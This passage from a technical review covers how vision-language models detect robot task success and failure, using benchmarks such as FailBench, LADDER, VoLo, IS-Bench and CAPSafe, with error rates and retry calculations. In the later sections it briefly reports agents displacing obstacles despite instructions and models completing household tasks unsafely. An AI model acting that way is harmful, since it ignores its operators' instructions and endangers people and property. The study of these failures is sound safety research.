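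*GridWM-Judge* reports that a VLM's verdict can also be reversed by harmless changes in the wording of the question, the order of the evidence or the way a scene is drawn. Its tests use simple grid worlds, so the size of the effect may differ for videos of robots.

### REFLECT's thirty real failures

FailBench also tests whether VLMs recognize REFLECT's 30 recordings from the toy kitchen as failures. In the main results, Gemini recognized 12, Gemma 22, and RoboReward-8B none. RoboFAC-7B recognized all 30, but it almost always answers "failure", so this result doesn't show that it can tell failures from successes.

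These 30 recordings come closer than the rest of FailBench to testing unstated preconditions. FailBench is meant to cover only execution failures, but about 14 of the 30 seem to be planning failures, such as turning on a microwave with its door open. Navasardyan and colleagues don't report separate results for the two groups.

The score for the same model also changes from one table to another.

| Failures recognized, out of 30 | Main results | Comparison of image treatments, full image | The same, cropped by Gemini |
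|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 22 | 19 | 24 |

The gap probably comes from different settings. The main results use each developer's recommended settings, which usually allow some randomness, while the comparison uses the most deterministic settings available. Navasardyan and colleagues describe both choices but don't comment on the gap. With only 30 recordings, each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, so a few different answers can change it substantially. Gemini's average over the other 13 sources was almost the same both times (0.77). The safest conclusion from the REFLECT recordings is that the model with the best average missed roughly half of a small set of real failures.

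### Cropping and voting

Cropping the image may help when the decisive detail is small. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini the instruction and four frames, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. They then cropped the video from any fixed camera to that rectangle and had Gemini judge the attempt as before.

Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797 (the abstract gives the gain as 2.4). It corrected 223 wrong answers and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The score rose by nearly 11 points on one simulated source with a wide view but fell by more than 4 points on two sources of real recordings. On REASSEMBLE it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

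With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, but enlarging the cropped image worked less well. Cropping apparently helps by removing distractions and doesn't make the model better at recognizing contact.

A majority vote among the three best detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. All three were apparently wrong on only 134 attempts, so at least one was usually right, but it is hard to tell which one. On REASSEMBLE, where combining detectors might have helped most, the vote scored 0.55.

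### Newer models and the limits of the test

FailBench omits several of the strongest models of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. LADDER tests some newer models on a related task, checking the subgoals of a plan. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tests other newer models on a question much like FailBench's, using one set of 268 attempts by inexpensive SO-101 robot arms and another of 459 attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

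| Model | SO-101 | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev-27B's base model | 88.1% | 79.4% |

The figures are balanced accuracy and can't be compared directly with FailBench's, although both tests draw partly on the same collections of recordings. Even so, the right-hand column gives little reason to think that newer general models have solved the problem. These models might do somewhat better with more images, since they received only four per attempt, while RoboJev-27B and its base model received ten and sometimes extra views of the end of the attempt.

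Chen trained RoboJev-27B on more than 52,000 attempts, including some by SO-101 robots. The training raised its score on those robots by 7 points but did not improve it elsewhere. FailBench found the same pattern for Guardian. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing the model, so the model's scores may be slightly too high.

Both tests cover only finished attempts. A detector can score well on FailBench without being able to spot a bad plan, predict a failure or name its cause. Nearly all of FailBench's recordings show arms with two-fingered grippers at a table, so the results may not apply to a robot that walks or drives around a kitchen.

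Some videos don't show the outcome, so better models can't remove every error. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot owners had shared online, and in 65 of them the labeler couldn't clearly tell whether the task had succeeded.

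## LADDER: how much checking each step raises task success

FailBench measures how often a VLM misjudges a finished attempt, but not how those mistakes affect a robot halfway through a task. *LADDER*, a benchmark published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on that. It runs the same low-level policies on the same tasks with and without a check after each step.

### The tasks

LADDER has 145 tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves objects between plates, towels, bins and pots. Each task has one to ten subgoals, each a single pick-and-place action such as putting a carrot on a plate. Most tasks form ladders, in which a longer task keeps all the subgoals of a shorter one and adds more. Each system attempted 2,024 episodes in three sets of tasks. A program used the simulator's state to determine which subgoals the robot had completed.

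Before the tests, scripted robots completed every subgoal in every layout, so no scene contains an obstacle such as a shut door or a microwave with a plate already in it. When a step fails, it is usually because the policy missed the object, dropped it or put it in the wrong place, and another attempt may well work. LADDER therefore measures how much a check helps a robot recover from failed skills, not from unstated preconditions.

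### The same policy with and without a check

In the simplest version, the low-level policy receives the whole instruction at once. In the others, it receives one subgoal at a time, usually from a list that Gemini 3.7 Flash writes at the start. The policy gives no signal when it has finished a subgoal, so these versions need a rule for when to move to the next one. One uses a timer. Another moves on when the gripper opens after it has been closed for a while, which suggests the robot has put something down.

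The version with a VLM check also waits for the gripper to open, but Gemini then uses the current camera images to judge whether the subgoal is finished. If Gemini judges it unfinished, the robot tries again. The privileged verifier reads the simulator's state instead of the images. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the whole task.

| How the policy gets its instructions | SimplerEnv-Long | RobotArena-∞-Long | RoboLab-Long | All |
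|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 8.7 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Subgoals on a timer | 17.4 | 15.2 | 25.6 | 18.4 |
| Subgoals, next one when the gripper opens | 21.5 | 16.2 | 28.1 | 21.7 |
| The same, with a VLM check | 25.2 | 24.2 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| Privileged verifier | 29.5 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 29.6 |

The first two overall figures were calculated for this report from the results for the three sets. SimplerEnv-Long and RobotArena-∞-Long use one low-level policy on a WidowX arm, and RoboLab-Long uses another on a Franka arm.

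Adding the check raised task success by 3.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 5.3. This gain is probably real, but it is only about a quarter of the checked robot's 14-point improvement over the policy alone. The rest came from splitting the instruction into subgoals and moving to the next subgoal at a sensible time.

The privileged verifier did 4.5 points better than the VLM check. Perfect success detection alone might add less than that, because the privileged verifier also received the correct subgoals and moved on almost as soon as the simulator registered success. With all three advantages, a robot using these policies still failed seven times in ten.

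Even with checking, the robot rarely completed long tasks. It succeeded on 58.4 per cent of tasks with two subgoals, against 26.9 per cent for the policy alone. With five subgoals, the success rates were 8.3 and 0 per cent. With ten, the robot with checking completed 4 of 136 episodes, and so did the robot with the privileged verifier.

Inner Monologue's success detector raised task success much more in 2022, though the test included only about 40 kitchen runs per system, and a person deliberately disturbed some of them.

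### Where the check gave no gain

Checking can't raise success much on tasks with a single subgoal, because even without checks the policy keeps trying until time runs out. The policy alone completed 82 of 96 such episodes, and the robot with checks completed 77.

Surprisingly, RoboLab-Long shows no sign of the gain seen in the other two sets. The robot succeeded in 28.1 per cent of episodes without a check and 25.6 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

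The likely reason is that the two versions used their time differently. On RoboLab-Long, the unchecked robot also moved on after 300 control steps (20 seconds) if it hadn't put anything down, and these timeouts caused 68 per cent of its moves to a new subgoal. When it reached the end of the list, it started again from the top, so it got a second chance at whatever it had missed, even though nothing checked what that was. The checked robot usually stayed with a subgoal until Gemini accepted it, and sometimes never got to the others.

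This suggests that returning to a skipped subgoal later can work as well as checking, at least when the subgoals don't depend on each other. For example, a robot clearing a table can leave an awkward spoon and deal with the plates first, but a robot heating soup can't put off opening the door, because later steps depend on it.

Across all three sets, the check added about 6 points on tasks with a single destination, tasks with a required order, and relay tasks, where an object must stop at one place before going to another. It made almost no difference when the robot had to sort objects into different places, leave certain objects alone, or handle identical ones. Most of these categories contain only 100 to 300 episodes, so the pattern is tentative.

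### From skipped steps to steps never started

The check changed the causes of failure much more than it changed the failure rate. The table gives percentages of all subgoals, averaged over the three sets.

| What happened to the subgoal | No check | VLM check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moved on before finishing it and never returned | 32.6 | 3.4 |
| The robot never started it | 5.7 | 21.8 |
| It failed for another reason | 17.2 | 27.8 |
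| Total not completed | 55.5 | 53.1 |

Without a check, the robot moved on from almost a third of its subgoals before finishing them. The check nearly eliminated this problem, but the robot then spent more time repeating difficult steps, and the episode often ended before it reached later steps. The share of subgoals completed rose by only about two percentage points.

More time would probably not have helped much. With checking, the robot had completed 42.1 per cent of all subgoals halfway through the allowed time and 49.5 per cent by the end. In the episodes LADDER's researchers watched, the policy spent most of its time moving around without reaching the object.

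Like Inner Monologue's success detector, the check covers only the current subgoal, so it misses a carrot that the robot later knocks off the plate. At least 6 per cent of the checked robot's subgoals were finished at some point but undone by the end. To catch these cases, the robot would have to recheck every earlier effect, as PLANEX did with its kernels, and VLMs do this poorly. When LADDER asked models about every subgoal in a scene, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly for only 70.8 per cent of images. GPT-6 Astra did so for 53.2 per cent.

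Checking each placement separately would not catch failures in which the robot completes every subgoal but breaks a rule of the task, such as by putting the orange in the bin before the banana. These made up 2.5 per cent of failed episodes across the ten systems tested, and 32.3 per cent of failures on tasks with a required order.

### Better skills: GPT-Policy and the real robots

GPT-Policy, another group's system, did far better than any version of the learned policies. In this system, GPT-6 Astra looks at the scene, chooses one command, such as moving the gripper to a point or closing it, and then looks again. GPT-Policy succeeded in 62.0 per cent of LADDER episodes, including 53 of the 136 with ten subgoals.

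GPT-Policy checks its work constantly, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from checking, because it also uses a different model and different skills, and receives exact depth measurements in simulation. Its model fees were also higher, averaging at most $4.02 per episode, compared with about 4.5 cents for the version with the VLM check.

PSP-Agent, which LADDER's researchers built, gives a better idea of how much the skills matter. It uses the same VLM as the checked policy but moves the arm with ready-made routines for picking and placing. It succeeded 40.1 per cent of the time, more often than the checked policy, because its better skills more than made up for its weaker checking. Its checks were worse at preventing skipped steps, and it left 16.2 per cent of its subgoals too early and never returned to them, almost five times the share for the checked policy.

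The researchers also tested three of the systems on real arms.

| Successful episodes | Policy alone | Subgoals and VLM check | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, one subgoal | 16 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| WidowX, two or three subgoals | 1 of 84 | 26 of 84 | 64 of 84 |
| Franka, two to five subgoals | 2 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 27 of 36 |

The gains from subgoals and checking together are too large to be due to chance. No real robot ran with subgoals but without the check, so the real-robot results don't show how much the check contributed. The simulated results suggest that it contributed less than the subgoals did.

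PSP-Agent's figure for the Franka arm is slightly high because the table leaves out a failed first attempt at one task. PSP-Agent ran that task in two sets of 12 episodes, failing all 12 in the first set and succeeding in three in the second. The table includes only the second set, and the paper gives no reason for the repeat.

### How the check decides that a step is done

Most details of LADDER's VLM check guard against accepting a step too soon. The check waits at least about a second after the gripper opens so that the object can settle. Gemini then counts the objects of the right kind at the destination instead of answering yes or no. If the plan has already put one carrot on the plate and the current step adds another, the count must reach two, so that the first carrot isn't mistaken for the second.

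An object still in the gripper doesn't count as placed, however close it is to the plate, because release is the step that fails most often. When the camera can't see into the destination container, Gemini reasons by elimination, so if no carrot is visible elsewhere and the gripper is empty, it concludes that the carrot is in the pot. This is sensible, but a carrot that had rolled off the table and out of view would also be counted as in the pot.

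PSP-Agent relies more on measurements. It checks a grasp by testing whether the object has left its original position or by measuring how far the gripper's jaws have closed. After trying every subgoal once, it makes a new plan from a fresh image. For an open surface such as a plate, its instructions tell the model to give the image more weight than the robot's own report, since an object may have rolled off after a successful release. For a deep container, the report gets more weight, because reaching in again might take the object back out. If the model returns an empty plan, meaning nothing is left to do, PSP-Agent asks the model again before stopping.

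In the simulated runs, Gemini made 23,145 checks for the version with the VLM check. Its "done" verdicts were correct 88.6 per cent of the time (precision), so about one in nine was a false success. It detected only 61.8 per cent of the subgoals that were done (recall) and marked the rest as unfinished.

LADDER's researchers also tested ten VLMs on stored images, where no robot acted on the answers. Four of the results are below.

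| Model | Finished subgoals recognized | Unfinished subgoals recognized | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.1% | 86.4% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 87.9% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59.4% | 96.6% | 0.78 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 0.76 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Astra have nearly equal balanced accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model made for robots, hardly ever accepts an unfinished subgoal but misses almost half of the finished ones. Astra misses fewer finished subgoals but wrongly accepts six times as many unfinished ones.

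All four lean towards "not done", whereas FailBench reports a bias towards declaring success. This may be because in FailBench the checker judges a whole attempt, usually from a video, while in LADDER it judges one placement at a single moment. Some of LADDER's unfinished subgoals may also be easy to recognize, such as those where the robot hasn't yet touched the object.

A check can perform better on stored images than during a run. Gemini 3.7 Flash recognized 80.6 per cent of finished subgoals in stored images from RoboLab-Long, but 62.7 per cent during actual runs. Many of the stored images came from robots controlled by other systems, and images taken just after a robot releases an object may be harder to judge because the arm is still in the way.

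### VoLo: counting the monitor's mistakes

VLMs also make most of their monitoring mistakes when they have more actions to choose from. *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a VLM checks the scene every five seconds while the low-level policy runs. The VLM can let the policy continue, move to the next subgoal or stop to recover. If it stops, it checks the scene more closely and may dismiss the alarm as false, rewrite the instruction, make a new plan or call a separate grasping routine.

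The system recovered in 38 of 70 episodes in which something went wrong, such as picking up the wrong object or getting stuck. The policy alone recovered in 11 of 86 such episodes.

Chen and colleagues then counted the errors of four VLMs over 90 episodes each. More than two-thirds of every model's errors were about completion, either accepting an unfinished subgoal or missing a finished one. GPT-5.5 made 44 errors in detecting failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 81, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B made 89. Since those 44 errors are less than a third of GPT-5.5's total, it must have made more than 88 completion errors, or at least about one per episode on average.

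By contrast, no model made more than nine planning errors in its 90 episodes. VoLo addresses unstated preconditions directly by using the planning prompt to instruct the model to include "implicit prerequisites", such as clearing an obstacle. But the low error count is weak evidence that this works, since it isn't clear how many tasks needed such a step.

The system completed more tasks with models that made fewer monitoring errors. It succeeded in 41.8 per cent of episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, 35.5 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-8B, none of which is among the newest models. A model that monitors well probably does other things well too, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

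In LADDER, VoLo succeeded in 25.3 per cent of episodes, no better than the simple check, although it called the VLM about twice as often. LADDER ran VoLo without the grasping routine, so it could change only what the same weak policy attempted next.

### What happens when the detector gets worse

VLMs differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of detector errors. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) isolated that effect by adding errors on purpose.

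LADDER's planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives a simulated two-armed robot one command at a time. A success detector decides when the robot has carried out the command and the planner should choose the next one. The detector is also a vision-language model, but it receives data from the simulator on which objects are touching, so it should be more accurate than one that relies on cameras.

With this detector, the robot completed 80.9 per cent of tasks with indirect instructions, such as putting the sourest fruit in the bowl, compared with 72.6 per cent when the planner instead chose a new command every eight seconds. The detector made no real difference on short, explicit tasks. Its benefit on long tasks is doubtful. One table gives success rates of 57.4 per cent with the detector and 52.4 per cent with the eight-second setup, but another gives 58.2 per cent for what should be the same eight-second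 setup.

Hu and colleagues then added random errors to the detector's output, either false successes or false failures, in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of cases. At 10 per cent, neither kind of error reduced task success, and the robot did slightly better, which may well be chance. At higher rates, false successes reduced task success drastically, while false failures had only a moderate effect.

A few false successes did no harm, possibly because the planner chooses a new command from current images after each report. If the lime is still on the table, the planner can order the same movement again. LADDER's simple check lacks this protection, because a subgoal that Gemini wrongly accepts never returns to the list.

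False failures may do more harm outside the experiment. Hu and colleagues point out that the errors they added were independent, so a detector that missed a finished command would probably recognize it at the next check. A real detector may keep missing it as long as the view stays the same.

### Retrying until the monitor reports success

A short calculation shows why the two errors differ so much. Suppose that a skill works with probability p on each attempt, and that the monitor accepts a failed attempt with probability b. The robot repeats the step until the monitor reports it as done. If repeating a finished step never undoes it, the chance that the robot moves on with the step really done is

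p / [p + (1 − p)b].

The rate of false failures doesn't appear in the formula, because under this assumption a false failure costs only another attempt.

But repeating a step that has already succeeded can often undo it. A robot that lifts a carrot off the plate to place it again may drop it. If every repeat starts the step from scratch, with the same chance p of success, false failures matter too, and the formula given earlier for Inner Monologue applies, where a is the chance of missing a success.

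Take Astra's rates on LADDER's stored images, so that a = 0.289 and b = 0.136, and a skill that works 70 per cent of the time. Of the attempts that Astra reports as done, the share that really are done is

0.7 × 0.711 / (0.7 × 0.711 + 0.3 × 0.136) = 0.92.

The chance of completing ten steps in a row is then about 45 per cent (0.92¹⁰, calculated with the unrounded figure). Without a check or retries, it would be 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰). If repeating a finished step never undoes it, the results with Astra improve to 94 per cent for one step and 57 per cent for ten.

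The same calculation for the other two models, with every repeat starting afresh, shows what a stricter monitor costs.

| Monitor | "Done" reports that are true | Ten steps all done | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 48% | 1.9 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 98% | 84% | 2.6 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 2 would be the best monitor for a robot with enough time, even though it has the lowest balanced accuracy of the three. Astra might work better for a robot with a tight time limit.

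These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent, that the skill works equally well every time, that repeating one step doesn't disturb the others, and that the robot has unlimited time. None of these assumptions holds in LADDER, where time ran out, objects knocked each other off plates, and some objects were much harder to grasp than others. This can explain why the actual success rate for ten subgoals was 3 per cent, even with the privileged verifier. The calculation can help identify which errors matter, but it doesn't reliably predict success rates.

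### When no attempt can succeed

LADDER has no equivalent of a shut microwave door, but its error rates allow a rough estimate of what would happen at one. If nothing opens the door and Astra is the monitor, the chance of at least one false success in five tries is

1 − 0.864⁵ = 0.52.

The rate for unfinished subgoals has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the result is between 38 and 63 per cent. With Gemini Robotics-ER 2, it would be about 11 per cent.

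Lowering the limit to two tries would cut the chance of a false success at the door to 25 per cent. But two tries are sometimes too few for an ordinary step. With Astra as the monitor, a skill that works 70 per cent of the time would get no "done" report in two tries 21 per cent of the time.

Reports of failure can also help the robot decide when to stop retrying. Five in a row would happen 2 per cent of the time with the ordinary skill, but 48 per cent of the time at the shut door. If one step in 20 has a violated precondition, five reported failures would raise the chance that this is such a step from 5 to about 55 per cent. At that point, the robot would do better to look for a cause than to try again. This estimate again depends on the errors being independent. If the robot's arm blocks the camera every time, five failure reports may mean only that the monitor has missed the same finished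 step five times.

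## Violated preconditions that leave no visible failure

Every step of a plan can look successful even when some preconditions are violated. A microwave without power can look the same to a camera as one that has heated the soup. A metal spoon hidden in the soup may damage the microwave even though the soup gets hot.

### False successes in joint movements and camera images

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured how much evidence of a failure remains after a robot records a success. In simulation, a scripted two-armed robot passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the object slightly before each attempt and varied its friction, so some attempts failed for physical reasons. A simple check of the arms' own movements then marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

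For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that had been marked as successes. According to the simulator, 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed. One detector used the velocities of the twelve arm joints to identify these false successes. Another used the object's position and visible area in the final camera image. The table shows their results on 150 attempts per task.

| Task and detector | False successes caught | True successes wrongly rejected |
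|---|---|---|
| Cube, joint velocities | 97.2% | 2.5% |
| Cube, camera | 98.6% | 1.3% |
| Peg, joint velocities | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Peg, camera | 93.8% | 1.0% |

Bedi warns that the figures for joint velocities are too optimistic. During the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the velocity measure differed by only about 0.1 per cent between true and false successes. The detector could use this difference because the simulated sensors had no noise, and Bedi argues that the noise in a real robot's sensors would hide it. Over the next 100 steps, the difference was nearly 4 per cent, which might still be detectable on a real robot, but Bedi did not repeat the test with added noise.

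The joint velocities may have been unusually informative for other reasons. Bedi attributes the cube result to a change in the load on the arm, so those cases were ordinary failures that a loose check had mislabelled. In the peg task, the script steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path revealed how far the peg had moved. A learned policy's path might not reveal this.

The task was also easy for the camera-based detector. It was trained on other attempts in the same scene, and the object's colour set it apart from the background. Bedi's 93.8 per cent shows that the image contained the necessary information, but a VLM might still miss it, since general VLMs in FailBench were close to chance on many real insertions.

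### Completing a task and completing it safely

A camera can also show the right outcome after the robot has done something dangerous. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a household simulator, where a VLM chooses one action at a time from the current images. The 161 scenarios contain 388 hazards, each with a safety condition and a time to check it. About a quarter of the conditions must hold before a risky action. For example, the robot must wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it. The others apply after a risky action. For example, the robot must turn off a burner after cooking.

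If the robot puts the apple down first and then wipes the plate, the final image shows an apple on a clean plate. IS-Bench still counts the run as unsafe, because the plate was dirty when the apple touched it. A clean plate is a precondition in the same broad sense as a bowl with no metal spoon in it.

Lu and colleagues compared three prompts. One contained a general reminder to consider hazards, another an instruction to identify the hazards before planning, and the third a list of the actual safety conditions. The table gives percentages for two of the models.

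| Model and prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | "Before" conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o, identify hazards first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o, conditions listed | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, identify hazards first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conditions listed | 66.3 | 58.8 | 100 |

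The paper's text says that safe completion stayed below 40 per cent, but Gemini reached 42.5 per cent even with the general reminder.

The simulator determined whether each task was complete. Even a success detector that made no mistakes would therefore have accepted every task GPT-4o completed, including the 47.5 per cent of all tasks that it completed unsafely.

Prompting GPT-4o to identify hazards first made it better at meeting the "before" conditions, but it completed far fewer tasks, so its rate of safe completion didn't change. The percentages for these models fit 80 tasks rather than 161. If there were 80 tasks, Gemini safely completed eight more with the same prompt, which could be chance. GPT-4o completed 22 fewer, which is too large a drop to be chance.

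Newer models still complete far more tasks than they complete safely. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88.0 per cent of IS-Bench tasks but only 25.8 per cent safely. GPT-5.2 completed 78.0 per cent, and 28.0 per cent safely. When the prompt included safety tips and required safety reasoning at every step, safe completion rose to 46.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, while overall completion fell by 6.0 and 3.3 percentage points respectively. With the same prompt, GPT-4o completed fewer tasks overall and fewer safely.

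*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on hazards that come from how objects are arranged, such as moving one object while another is standing on it. GPT-5.4 completed 73 per cent of these tasks but only 40 per cent safely, although its prompt included the instruction to "place special emphasis on safety". More detailed safety prompts helped some models but sometimes reduced the number of tasks they completed. GPT-5.4 also had difficulty acting safely in one set of comparison tasks without such hazards, where it completed 86 per cent but only 3 per cent safely.

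### Metal in the microwave

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the soup example. In one task, the robot has to microwave a plate with a slice of potato on it. A metal spoon is already in the microwave, and a metal knife is on the plate. Another plate is metal, and one of the potatoes is past its date. The model receives a complete written description of the scene, so it doesn't have to recognize anything in an image. It writes the whole plan in advance, and a text simulator checks each action for hazards, then checks for any that remain at the end.

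The 243 tasks average 12 potential hazards each. Farag and colleagues tried several prompts, and three appear below. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of tasks completed, and the second is the percentage completed safely.

| Model | Ordinary examples | Safe examples and guidelines | The same, then a review of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4 / 35.8 | 93.8 / 76.1 | 90.1 / 78.2 |
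| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 / 25.9 | 82.3 / 53.5 | 78.6 / 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.1 / 25.1 | 79.8 / 53.1 | 60.9 / 48.2 |

Safety instructions worked much better here than in IS-Bench and had little downside, at least until GPT-5-mini began revising its own plans. But the guidelines summarized the kinds of hazard in the test, so they partly listed the missing preconditions, and a robot's owner would have to know what to put in them.

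In preliminary experiments, letting the models choose actions one at a time with feedback made no significant difference. Farag and colleagues suggest that the models already had all the relevant information before they started. The feedback may also have given them few reasons to act differently, since a microwave with a spoon inside still switches on.

### A real robot that checks its own records

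In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 model as the planner for Mobipick, a mobile robot with one arm. The planner checks its progress against a written record of the scene, with entries such as "on(object, table_1)". These entries come from the arm camera's most recent view of each table. The robot can't directly sense whether it is holding something. As with PLANEX, the check is reliable only if the record is accurate.

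In one run, the robot Mobipick gathered objects from several tables onto one. It put down a box without looking at the table again, relying on an old record of where there was room. The placement worked because the table still had plenty of space. In a simpler task, the robot sometimes put things down without checking for free space at all, which usually caused no trouble. A monitor that checks only the result would count every successful placement as a good step, so the robot would get no warning before the table filled up.

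The planner's prompt lists past mistakes, including placing an object after recognizing that the record is out of date. It is unclear from the paper whether that entry was added before or after this run.

Lima and colleagues describe no run in which a false entry led the planner to accept a failed step, but they report demonstrations rather than failure rates, so the paper can't show how often this would happen. A second language model checks whether the robot has made a real attempt at the task, but its input includes the same record along with the rest of the log, so it would probably repeat any error in that record.

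### When no sensor registers the condition

A better VLM wouldn't detect the power cut, so the robot needs a different sensor. A microphone could pick up the hum of a running microwave. Sound may have helped REFLECT explain real failures, though the test was small.

The evidence on touch is weaker. Bedi added force readings to the joint-velocity detector and found no measurable improvement, but gives no figures. The test used a simulator without sensor noise, where joint velocities were more informative than they would be on a real robot. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a robot could feel when a microwave door latches or a peg reaches the bottom of its hole.

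Extra sensors help only if the robot uses them at the right moment. For example, it could find a submerged spoon by stirring the soup, but something must first prompt it to stir.

### When nobody asked about it

CAPSafe also tests whether models recognize a hazard when asked about a single action. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2 per cent of unsafe actions, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, identified 91.8 per cent. With ordinary examples, however, only 37 per cent of Gemini's plans and 28 per cent of Qwen's were free of hazards.

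Part of this gap arises because the chance of missing at least one hazard grows with the number of hazards. If a plan involves 12 hazards and the model misses each one independently 8.2 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of plans will avoid them all, which is not far above Qwen's result. The same calculation gives Gemini 91 per cent, so most of its failures must have another cause. Gemini evidently had the knowledge but didn't apply it while planning. IS-Bench is consistent with this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro met every "before" condition once the prompt listed them.

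The obvious remedy is to ask about every action before the robot performs it. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a guard that does this, and tests whether a model can predict from the current state if the next action is safe. The test uses the 59 IS-Bench tasks that have conditions to meet before an action.

Asking this often causes false alarms. In CAPSafe's single-action test, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 22.7 per cent of safe actions and Qwen3-32B rejected 6.6 per cent. If Qwen's errors were independent from step to step, it would stop the robot at least once in 74 per cent of plans with 20 safe steps. The figure for household chores is probably lower, because CAPSafe's safe actions all involve objects that could be dangerous in another state.

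Asking "Is this action safe?" is useful because nobody has to name the hazard in advance. But CAPSafe draws its hazards from a list of 41 causes that its designers had thought of, and IS-Bench draws its hazards from 30 safety principles. Neither test shows how well such a general question would reveal a danger that the designers had missed.

### When the harm appears later

After the robot switches on a burner, a monitor correctly reports that the burner is on. The danger comes from leaving it on, perhaps after the robot has turned its camera away, so the robot has to keep track of the burner and return to it at the right time.

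Sima and colleagues built a memory that stores the scene as a graph. After each action, a VLM updates only the part of the graph that involves the objects in the current and next actions, so a running tap stays on record when it leaves the camera's view. The system checks the graph against a set of safety rules and, if a rule applies, advises the planner on what to do and when. With GPT-4o, the memory raised safe completion from 35.3 to 66.2 per cent, and overall completion rose slightly.

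The persistent record accounted for part of the benefit. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the robot dealt with 89.4 per cent of the hazards that remained after a risky action. When the system rebuilt the whole graph from the current images at every step, it dealt with only 72.3 per cent. The rules came from general safety principles written beforehand, so these results show the value of remembering known kinds of hazard.

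A robot can also act too early. Early versions of the advice sometimes made the robot turn off a tap before it had filled the cup. Sima and colleagues had the system revise its advice after practice runs, and by the end the robot left the tap on until the water was no longer needed.

A robot can also cause damage unrelated to the step's intended effect. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites experiments from *SafeHarness* in which agents displaced obstacles in most episodes despite instructions to avoid them. If a robot carrying the soup knocks over a vase, "the bowl is in the microwave" is still true. A monitor could check what else changed, as LangPert does, but benchmarks like IS-Bench don't measure how well this works, because they count only hazards their designers labelled.

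Some harm appears only after the run has ended. For example, checking a cooked meal's position or temperature would not predict illness from an old potato in it. CAPSafe provides the fact that the potato has expired as text, but a real robot would have to find and read the date before cooking.

### When the harm comes before the check

Lima and colleagues' planner receives information about unexpected events only between actions. They tested the same design on a simulated farm robot, Valdemar, with a battery that drained quickly. If the charge ran low just after the robot started driving, the robot could keep moving away from its charging station until that drive ended. It always got back in the reported trials, but a robot with less charge might not. A monitor that runs during the action, as in DoReMi, would help only if it could also interrupt the drive.

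A person prevented one accident on the real Mobipick by pressing the emergency stop. The planner had chosen to pick up a small screwdriver, although its prompt included a warning that the screwdriver was hard to grasp, and the arm had begun a movement that would have hit the table. The planner detected the stop and waited, which was the right response, but it hadn't detected the danger.

Sensing before acting can avoid this kind of harm. In another Mobipick run, the robot had to carry a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. It was not allowed to put anything on a table it hadn't looked at, but with the box in its gripper, it could not point the camera at the table without tipping out the multimeter. The planner accounted for this by sending the robot to look at table 2 before fetching the box.

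Both rules were already in the prompt, so this single run shows that the planner could combine stated conditions, but not that it could discover a missing one. IS-Bench gives broader evidence that models can take precautions before an action, but again mainly when someone lists the conditions for them.

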